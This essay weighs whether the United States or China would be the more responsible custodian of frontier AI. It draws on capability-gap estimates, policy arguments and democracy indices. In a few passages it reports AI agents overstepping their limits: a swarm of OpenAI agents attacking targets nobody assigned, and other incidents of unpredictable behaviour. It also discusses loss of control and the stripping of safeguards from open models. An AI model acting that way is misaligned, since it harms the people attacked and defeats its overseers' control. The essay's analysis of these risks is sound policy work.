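# Should the United States lead frontier AI? How to judge which states would be responsible custodians of powerful technology

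## What it means to call a state a custodian of AI

Many American officials, AI companies and commentators argue that the United States should build the most advanced artificial intelligence before China does. Part of the argument is ordinary rivalry between two large powers. The rest is the claim that AI may soon give great power to whoever has the best systems, and that it would be safer to trust the American state with that power than the Chinese state. A custodian of a powerful technology is a state that holds it and that people trust to keep it safe, use it with restraint and answer for its use.

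### Frontier AI and the power people expect from it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large language models and the "agents" that companies build from them to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same model can write software, work on a mathematics problem and look for weaknesses in a company's network. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, lies somewhere between the two. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, describe it as the point where AI systems match or outperform humans on most cognitive tasks.

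American politicians now use these words loosely. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. An official who talks about leading in superintelligence may therefore mean only leading in AI.

AI could shift power between states, most immediately through cyberattacks. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, breaking into a system is mostly coding aimed at someone else's computers, so a model that codes well is already partway to being a weapon. AI research is also mostly software work, so a model that codes on its own can help build its successor, and a country a few months ahead might then pull further away. Some people think that, at the extreme, this could lead to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that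 its holder could impose its will on all rivals.

The Harvard economist Jason Furman disagrees with this picture. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he says that the race has no finish line, and compares better models to ever faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. But he makes exceptions for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, which are the fields his opponents worry about most.

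AI could also shift power from citizens to their own government, and this risk is not specific to China. Governments have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police, clerks and censors to carry out their orders. Those people can refuse, leak or quit, which makes it harder for a ruler to do something terrible. If AI systems do the work instead, that check weakens. Surveillance also becomes easier, because AI can read messages that no police force has the staff to read.

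### Who builds it

Companies build frontier AI in both the United States and China. The American ones are private, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and writes about AI risk, divides the Chinese ones into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a handful of startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Most of them release their best systems as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter the models. Other countries build little frontier AI. Furman says Europe has one "OK" frontier model and is not in the running.

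The Communist Party supervises Chinese companies in a way that Washington does not supervise American ones. 80,000 Hours reports that when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. Chinese models also censor politically sensitive topics. But Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a sign of looser state control in an April 2025 law that promised private firms stronger rights.

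So neither government controls frontier AI the way it controls its nuclear warheads. Calling the United States a custodian of AI means judging both its companies and the government's control over them, and the companies and the government can favor different policies. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems behaved unpredictably, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to agree to one, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg Businessweek survey.

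### How far ahead the United States is

Analysts usually measure the American lead in months, by taking the best Chinese model's score today and checking how long ago an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and every top-scoring model in that time was American.

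In Epoch's data, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April of that year, so the Chinese model was about seven and a half months behind. DeepSeek's score has an uncertainty range of roughly 141 to 147, however, so the lag of any single model is only a rough estimate. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

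In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results of a joint test by the British and American government institutes. In a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. A country can catch up at web design and still be well behind at breaking into networks, and the second ability matters more for the question of custody.

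Percentages are the other common way to state the gap, and they make it look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gave "around 3 percent" and called it the lowest on record, which fits with Stanford's lower figure only if the two come from different tests. Inc. Russia traces the 3 percent to Bloomberg Intelligence and to a September ranking called LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. When both models sit near the top of a test, a few points can stand for a lot of months. On a harder index the picture changes: Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, of 27 November 2026, cites Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for the leading American model and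 47 for the leading Chinese one, a gap of 28 percent. (Artificial Analysis had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.)

Most estimates from the last months of 2026 are close to Epoch's average. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. On cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the gap for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field. The Decoder reports that the UK institute had earlier put open models four to seven months behind on cyber, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware forecasts that the general gap could widen to nine months as Washington closes loopholes in its export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to named countries, but the article partly relies on Epoch's cyber figure as if it covered all capabilities. A ChinaTalk analysis, online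 by early December, also estimates about nine months. It adds two months to Epoch's seven because American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

A reasonable estimate of the lead at the end of 2026 is therefore six to nine months, with better evidence for the low end. The lead may hardly matter in everyday commercial use. When Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same online coffee shop, most produced a working site, and Kimi K3 did the job for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

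The lead would probably be longer if China had to work alone. ChinaTalk reports that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would expect a gap of about 13 months on that basis. The institute estimates that China makes up about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to millions of questions. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress came this way.

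### Five duties of a custodian

"Responsible" is too vague to judge a state by, so it helps to split custody into five duties, each of which a state can meet or fail independently of the others.

1. Keeping the technology secure. Thieves and spies should not be able to take the model or the methods behind it. Distillation makes this hard even without a break-in: Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.
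2. Keeping it under control. The failure here is loss of control, an outcome in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.
3. Using it with restraint abroad, in war, in espionage and in dealings with weaker countries.
4. Not turning it on one's own citizens, whether through surveillance, censorship or policing.
5. Answering to others for its use. At home that means courts, legislators and a press that can find out what happened. Abroad it means allies and anyone else who bears the risk. The United States slipped on this duty in 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

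China's scores differ widely from one duty to another. In February 2025 Chinese AI scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a national counterpart to other countries' safety institutes and proposed international cooperation to prevent serious AI risks. This is some evidence that China meets the second duty, though a new institution is weaker evidence than a well-controlled system. In the same period Chinese companies were releasing models that did not answer questions about subjects the Communist Party considers sensitive, which clearly violates the fourth duty. The answer to whether China is "responsible" about AI therefore depends on which of these facts comes up first.

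The duties also conflict. Secrecy protects a model from thieves but hides it from inspectors. Publishing a model's parameters lets outsiders examine it, but it also lets them remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back. People have good reasons to weigh the five duties differently. A researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years may care most about control. A dissident has reason to put the fourth duty first, and a citizen of a small country the third. Any judgment about which state is the better custodian requires weighing these duties, and evidence alone cannot determine the weights.

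### What the two governments say

American politicians of both parties talk about winning at AI. Elgan (2026) quotes several of them in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* and disagrees with them all. In September 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins". The same month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, has said that American prosperity and safety depend on "our ability to win the AI race", citing the danger of Chinese weapons and cyberattacks on American industry. In November the White House promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI", its abbreviation for super intelligence.

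None of these speakers claims that the United States would hold the technology well. Trump and Bessent are talking about the value of the prize, and Coons about what China might do with it, which bears on only the third of the five duties. Others make the claim about custody more clearly. Anthropic has argued it at length in a paper about 2028, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks of a lead over "authoritarian regimes", basing the argument on the type of government. A columnist in the Hindustan Times argues from durability instead, saying that the American constitution has lasted 238 years and that AI will strain China's one-party system much more.

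The size of the measured US lead seems to have little effect on how people in Washington talk about China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that evaluations kept placing China behind over the past year, while people in Washington kept describing it as catching up. Qian asked some of them how far ahead the US would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

Beijing's official language emphasizes cooperation. At the World AI Conference in 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for "global solidarity" and for AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and fair. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, China spoke of shaping AI by values common to all humanity and of helping poorer countries close the digital divide, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The article itself is blunter, and treats American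 warnings about Chinese AI as lobbying for another round of measures to hold China down. Li's list addresses the second duty, and the promise to share the benefits partly answers fears about the third. The official statements don't address surveillance or censorship at home, the issues China's critics press hardest.

A careful judge would work through these questions in order, first writing out the full argument for an American lead so that each premise can be challenged. The judge would then compare how well each of the two states is governed now, whether its restraints would last, and how it behaved with earlier powerful technologies. The next questions are specific to AI, namely who would keep it under control and what each government would do with power that nobody could later take away. Before reaching a verdict, the judge should hear from people who live under neither government, since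 they would bear the consequences without a vote in either country. Whether the better custodian should race is a separate question that comes last, because a state could win every earlier comparison and still make the world more dangerous by hurrying.

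## Setting out the argument for an American lead

People who want the United States to lead in AI seldom write out their argument step by step. Written that way, it looks like this:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever has the best systems.
2. Someone will build it soon.
3. Only the United States and China have a realistic chance of getting there first.
4. The leading country's political system will shape what people do with AI.
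5. The American system is the safer of the two.
6. So the United States should lead.

The claims about AI's power, its timing and the likely leaders are predictions that can be checked against later events. The claim about political systems is also factual, but much harder to test. The claim about which lead would be "safer" mixes fact and value, because it depends on how much weight someone gives to spying at home, for example, compared with wars abroad. The conclusion is a judgment about what to do, and it doesn't follow from the five premises alone, since some third arrangement might be better than a lead by either country.

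### The case for each premise

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei illustrates the power at stake by picturing a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on making drones, 10 million on weapons research and so on. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he suggests that AI might find a rival's nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the rival's nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches.

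Hardly anyone expects China to be three years behind, though. The present gap is six to nine months, and even Anthropic hopes for only one to two years. So the comparison with the swordsmen is fair only if a small lead grows into a big one. Amodei thinks it could, once AI helps to design its own successors. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts it. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), he points out that many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected an enduring American advantage, but the monopoly lasted four years. Faster progress could still make a short lead more valuable, because if AI improves twice as fast, a six-month lead covers twice as much improvement.

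Amodei says that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early version of the case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. The claim that "someone" will build it is a different kind of prediction, because it depends on what people choose to do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or puts it in the hands of authoritarian powers. When a company builds AI because it expects someone else to, its progress gives others the same reason to continue.

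Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sketches two possible futures, gives the fullest defense of the two-country premise. Anthropic argues that China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies pursuing frontier AI. The paper also shows how unequal the two countries are, citing an analysis of the companies' plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

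The premise about political systems contains two claims. The first is that a government will use AI much as it uses its other tools, so a state that censors and spies will use AI to do both. As evidence, Anthropic points to what China already does, including its surveillance in Xinjiang. The second is that AI will spread its makers' values to whoever uses it. Drexel's evidence counts against this claim. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, but China used it for censorship, with help from American companies. He accepts that values can be built into AI more directly than into earlier technologies, and Chinese rules already require leading models to "uphold core socialist values". But he thinks this takes deliberate effort, and that Washington has made little. If he is right, an American lead wouldn't spread American values by itself. This doesn't affect the first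 claim, about how governments behave.

Amodei's defense of the American system is more guarded than most politicians'. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he lists the actors he fears, most dangerous first: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He ranks democracies second because a government that needs fewer people to carry out its orders could also get around democratic safeguards. He says some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies, but doesn't name them. He compares democracies to an immune system because they are needed to fight autocracies but can also turn on their own people. For example, it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation Americans hold in public. Nobody could have listened to all of these conversations before, but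 AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties.

As a remedy, he wants new laws that would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk from private companies, and give anyone facing government action an AI as capable as the government's. In this version of the argument, the claim that the American system is safer depends partly on laws he is still asking for.

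Ben Buchanan, who was President Biden's special adviser on AI, and his former White House colleague Tantum Collins argue in *The Bitter Struggle* (2026) that democracies must not lose the contest over AI. But they also argue that the conflict AI will cause inside democracies is a deeper challenge than the rivalry with autocracies.

### What the people making the argument stand to gain

Anthropic asks the US government for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and support for exporting American AI. The first two would hold back its Chinese competitors, and the third would help it find customers. When *The Adolescence of Technology* came out, The Decoder reported that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track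 migrants.

The others have interests too. Buchanan and Collins helped shape Biden's AI decisions, so their book partly defends their own record. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI around the time he published his essay. The Trump administration wants American companies to win markets, and its 2025 AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", promotes exports of American chips and models.

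Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece on a progressive news site, goes further and calls the Chinese threat a performance that executives and officials use to sell an unpopular program. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their area. The poll shows that building more data centers needs a justification, but not that the people who cite China are insincere. Some of them argue against their own commercial interest. Amodei, for example, put AI companies on his list of dangerous actors, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry, Anthropic included, to slow down. A self-serving argument can still be sound, so the interests of the people making it are a reason to check its premises carefully.

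### Where supporters disagree

Supporters don't agree on who "we" are. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, build quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of its benefits to any country that backed them, until even the holdouts preferred to stop competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Cold War ended. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who opposes the plan, reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", but he doesn't name them.

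In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes the coalition more open. Countries would keep full authority over their own affairs, and any state that met the standards could join, ideally including the whole world. One standard is having safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which would itself have to pass new laws to qualify.

The White House plan aims for an American victory, and Anthropic's *2028* is closer to that position than its language suggests. It refers throughout to a lead for "democracies", but in its hopeful scenario every leading AI company is American. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands help make the chips, and allies buy the finished models. All these countries would be on the winning side, but they would still have to trust Washington with a technology they could not build themselves.

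An American lead also raises the question of whether the government or the companies should be in charge. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over AGI development before the end of the decade, because he thought no startup could handle superintelligence. Amodei now worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be left in full control, and wants checks on both. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?*, Buchanan similarly says that the technology must not concentrate too much power in the hands of corporations and the state.

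Nobody has yet settled whether the United States should lead frontier AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. If Ferguson is right, an American lead in practice means a lead for whichever American company is ahead.

The disagreement with the largest practical consequences is over the purpose of the lead. Some supporters want dominance. Drexel says that many leaders assume, often without saying so, that mastering AI first would increase American power in every area. Others want a margin for safety. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan argues for building a lead over China and using it to put safety first. Anthropic wants both, hoping for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 that would give democracies "breathing room"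 to set the rules, and expecting that lead to deter aggression and keep growing.

Time spent on testing reduces a country's lead. If the United States is nine months ahead and its companies spend six of those months on testing, it is three months ahead when they finish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. He also says, in a passage that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*, that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A lead of six to nine months is too short for a delay of a year or two. For a delay that long, either the lead has to grow to roughly the size Anthropic wants and America has to give most of it up, or China has to slow down as well.

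American officials have mostly treated the lead as something to keep. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, put it at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". He treats those months as a reason not to slow down, whereas on the safety-margin view they are the time available for doing so.

### A lead in what?

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that "lead" has no fixed meaning. It could refer to the best models, cyberattack or defense, robotics, autonomous weapons, manufacturing, energy and computing power, or the use of AI in schools, factories and government offices, and one country may not be ahead in all of them. Anthropic divides the contest into four "fronts": the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution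 abroad, and resilience, meaning a country's political stability through the economic upheaval. It calls intelligence the most important and leaves resilience aside.

Bauschard suggests asking what any supposed lead would let one side do to the other. Does it help attackers or defenders? Does it work outside a benchmark? Is it big enough to beat the other side's countermeasures? Can the country deploy it at scale, and will it outlast the next model release?

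Anthropic's Mythos Preview does well on most of these. The model can find software flaws by itself and chain them into an attack, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave it to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. 80,000 Hours expects China to have an equally good model within months of Mythos, but that is long enough to patch a browser. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, its government could have used those months to break into American systems. So a short lead can matter a great deal if it is in the right ability and the leading country uses the time.

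The same questions count against other parts of the case. Anthropic reports that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and DeepSeek's models are months behind the frontier. Surveillance and censorship at home don't need the world's best model either. An American lead of a year might delay the worst uses of AI against Chinese citizens by about a year, but it would not prevent them. Amodei warns that even a balance of power between countries could leave autocracies free to repress their own people, and he hopes that democracies with the upper hand could "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Containing them would take far more than a margin for safety. Anyone who wants an American lead mainly for the sake of people in China therefore needs the dominance version of the argument, and has to defend what America would do with it.

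Military power also requires more than good models. Bauschard says that drones require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and a way to move them to the battlefield. America's advantage in computing power doesn't supply these. Anthropic also admits that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to work faster at home and selling them more cheaply abroad. The United States could therefore lead in AI models without leading in the manufacturing that a war would depend on.

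### Instead of what?

The argument is strongest when the alternative is a Chinese lead, because then the only question is which of the two governments is safer. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of AI "that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks they could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard objects that Amodei fears AI escaping human control but imagines China's AI as an obedient weapon. That is a little unfair, because the passage allows for both outcomes. Amodei's praise for American companies is less convincing, because in the same essay he describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, and says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

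Anthropic warns in its introduction of China "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", but in the pessimistic scenario it describes in detail, Chinese models are still a few months behind in 2028. That gap is similar to the one in 2026, though China has gained ground by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply. Given how few advanced chips China can make, near-parity is a more realistic alternative to an American lead than a Chinese lead is.

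If the alternative to an American lead is parity, the argument relies on another claim, that close races are dangerous. Anthropic says that companies that feel a rival close behind them will test models less before release, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. This may well be true, but it is a reason to want either country to have a wide lead, since a comfortable Chinese lead would also give Chinese companies time for testing. The case for an American lead still has to show that America would use the time better. Parity also has the advantage that if neither country can overpower the other, neither has to be trusted with unlimited power, although, as Amodei warns, each could still oppress its own people.

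With a shared project or shared rules, the choice becomes one between the United States holding the most advanced AI alone and holding it under checks that other countries take part in. A person could be sure that Washington is safer than Beijing and still prefer the checks. Drexel, who wants America to compete hard, thinks people dismiss this option too quickly. An agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear weapons seemed fanciful early in the Cold War, but the two countries later accepted test bans, inspections and a treaty against the spread of the bomb. He thinks clever nuclear diplomacy contributed more to America's victory over the Soviet Union than nuclear superiority did. Anthropic also supports talks with China on safety but thinks they will go best when America is far ahead, which makes the lead a way to get an agreement. Whether that would work depends on how Beijing reacts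 to falling behind.

The last alternative is that nobody builds AGI, at least for now. Tegmark argues that companies will learn to build AGI before anyone learns to control it. He therefore calls the race a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes. On this view, it doesn't matter which government would be the better custodian, because neither would stay in control of AGI for long. He would allow every AI tool that people can control, but hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe, as governments do with new drugs.

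Amodei agrees that losing control is a real risk, but he rejects the idea that it is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. Much of the dispute is about whether people are more likely to lose control of AI or to end up under a dictatorship they cannot remove. Someone who fears dictatorship more has a reason to want a democracy to lead, while someone who fears losing control more has a reason to want everyone to stop. Tegmark's plan also has a weakness, since it needs China to hold back its own companies. He thinks China would do so without a treaty, because no government wants to lose control of its country to a machine.

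## Measuring how well each state is governed

The case for an American lead depends on the American system being the safer of the two, and a sensible place to start is to compare how well each country is governed now. Several organizations score almost every government each year. These scores are useful if the reader knows what went into them.

### How the indices are built

Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, is a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts answer its fixed questions about countries they know (Nord, Altman and colleagues, *Democracy Report 2026*, 2026). One question is whether the legislature would investigate an executive that broke the law. Experts answer on a scale, usually from 0 to 4. One expert's 3 may be another's 2, so V-Dem uses a statistical model to estimate how strict and how consistent each expert is.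 Many experts have also rated the same imaginary countries, which helps V-Dem compare their standards. The model gives a best estimate for each real country, with a range of uncertainty.

From these estimates V-Dem builds its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parts. The electoral part, E, covers free and fair elections, the right to vote, and freedom of speech, the press and association. The liberal part, L, covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the power of courts and the legislature to check the executive. V-Dem combines them like this:

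Index = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

Half the weight is on the product of the two parts, so a country needs high values on both to score well. The exponent lowers the score for middling elections, so an E of 0.5 counts as only 0.33. In 2025 the United States had an E of 0.74 and an L of 0.75. The three terms are 0.155, 0.188 and 0.233, which add up to just under 0.58. V-Dem publishes 0.57, which it calculates from unrounded figures.

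Freedom House, an advocacy group in Washington, uses a simpler method. It asks 25 questions worth up to four points each, with up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. IntelliNews' *Democracy fading as autocractic rulers gain ground* explains that staff, analysts and outside advisers agree on the final scores, and that the aim is to assess individuals' freedom rather than governments' performance.

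The World Bank (2025) bases its Worldwide Governance Indicators on 35 existing sources, including household and company surveys and expert assessments, rather than rating countries itself. It gives each country six scores, for citizens' say in government, political stability, government effectiveness, quality of regulation, rule of law and control of corruption. The scores usually run from about −2.5 to 2.5. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) describes a new scale from 0 to 100 with fixed reference points, which replaces percentile ranks. This is an improvement, since a country's percentile could fall only because other countries did better.

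None of these indices measures how a government treats people beyond its borders or how it handles dangerous technology. V-Dem and Freedom House largely leave out competence, so a country can do well on both even if its hospitals are failing. An efficient government that jails its critics can still do well on the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, which is based on perceptions and so partly measures reputation.

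| State | V-Dem index, 2025 | Electoral part | Liberal part | World Bank government effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 2.11 |
| South Africa | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.86 | −0.42 |
| United States | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Singapore | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 2.26 |
| China | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.68 |

The margins are one standard deviation. The effectiveness scores come from two pages on the statistics site HistorySaid, *G20* and *China*, which date them to 2025. The World Bank's 2025 edition stops at 2024, so the scores may be from 2024.

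Singapore scores slightly higher than America on the liberal part of V-Dem's index, though the difference is well within the margin of error. V-Dem's experts now see the two governments as about equally bound by courts, legislature and law. Singapore's overall score is much lower because of its elections and its limits on speech.

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 points out of 100, down from 84, and still rates it Free. South Africa also has 81, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*, and Voronoi (2026) lists Finland at the top with 100. Freedom House rates China Not Free and has given it fewer than ten points in recent editions.

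### The fall in the American score

Between 2024 and 2025 the American score on V-Dem's index fell 24 percent, from 0.75 to 0.57, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. Nord and colleagues call this the largest one-year fall in American history, in data that go back to 1789. The fall returned the score to its level in 1965, the year of the Voting Rights Act, but they stress that the faults are different now. Many Black Americans could not vote before that law, while the problem in 2025 was how much power the president had gathered and how little anyone checked him.

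Congress did worst, with the score for legislative constraints on the president falling from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a hundred years. (The report calls this a loss of one-third, but its figures give 29 percent.) The score is based on individual questions rated from 0 to 4. Between 2023 and 2025, the rating for whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 to 2.3, and the rating for oversight by other bodies, such as auditors and prosecutors, fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

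Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 over the same two years, and civil rights and equality before the law fell from 0.94 to 0.82. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84 in 2025, and freedom of association barely changed.

Nord and colleagues cite events to support the ratings. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all of them minor. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and fired inspectors general (internal auditors) at at least 17 agencies. The Pentagon told reporters to publish only information it had authorized.

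The election scores did not change, because V-Dem updates them only in election years. The 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. The midterms of November 2026 will not count until the next report.

V-Dem also sorts countries into four classes, and the United States fell from "liberal democracy" to "electoral democracy" for the first time in over 50 years. This widely reported change of class adds little to the score, as four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say in a commentary at the back of the same report. They consider the boundaries between the classes arbitrary, and they criticize the report for inflated language and for paying too little attention to uncertainty. The exact rank is also uncertain, since the range within one standard deviation of 0.57 includes every country from 42nd to 61st. The four investigators do agree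 with the report about the American fall itself, which they call "the big story" of the year.

Other indices show a much smaller drop. Based on figures in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026), the United States' score fell by about 4 percent in 2025 on Freedom House's index and by under 3 percent on that of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a British research company. The scales measure different things, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. V-Dem's formula also multiplies its two parts, so losses in both compound. The electoral part alone fell by only 12 percent. But all the indices fell, and Freedom House says that none of the 88 countries it rates Free lost more than the United States' three points that year. The decline also began well before 2025. Democracy Without Borders reports that the United States has lost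 12 points on Freedom House's scale in 20 years, three times the average loss in the European Union.

The most recent reading, Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), covers July to October and rates one area of American democracy as stable, five as under pressure and two as of serious concern.

The United States still scores closer to Denmark than to China. Its score is 0.31 below Denmark's and 0.53 above that of China, which ranks 171st, next to Venezuela and Belarus. Another year as bad as 2025 would lower the American score to about 0.39, level with Ecuador's. The current scores don't show whether the country will recover or keep falling.

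### How far to trust the experts

Much of this rests on expert opinion, and experts can share the same errors. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng tested the claim that democracy is declining around the world. Democratic backsliding happens when a government already in office weakens elections, courts, legislatures or rights. Little and Meng used facts that anyone can check, such as how well ruling parties do in elections, rather than expert judgments. If leaders everywhere were rigging the system, they should be losing less often. Little and Meng found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade.

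They suggest two explanations. Experts who keep reading that democracy is dying may mark down the countries they rate, in which case some of the decline is an illusion. Or leaders may have turned to subtler methods that leave election results looking normal, such as putting pressure on newspaper owners, in which case the decline is real and the countable facts miss it. A guide by the university consortium Democratic Erosion (2025) describes the same trade-off between subjective measures, which are more open to bias, and objective ones, which can miss the parts of erosion that are hard to count.

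V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on what people mean by democracy, because a measure built on election results leaves out most of what V-Dem's index covers. They also checked whether experts had lowered their old ratings. Experts had left the great majority unchanged and revised the rest in both directions, so revisions did not cause the decline. This is a fair answer to one version of the charge, but experts could still have been too pessimistic in their new ratings.

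In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict the expert indices' scores, then comparing the predictions with the actual scores. They found some backsliding, but it started later and was milder than some of the indices suggest. This is a notable concession because John Gerring is one of V-Dem's principal investigators.

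The dispute, however, is about the world average, and Little and Meng could be right about the world as a whole even though the United States fell sharply in one year. V-Dem's global average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025, and 175 of the 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

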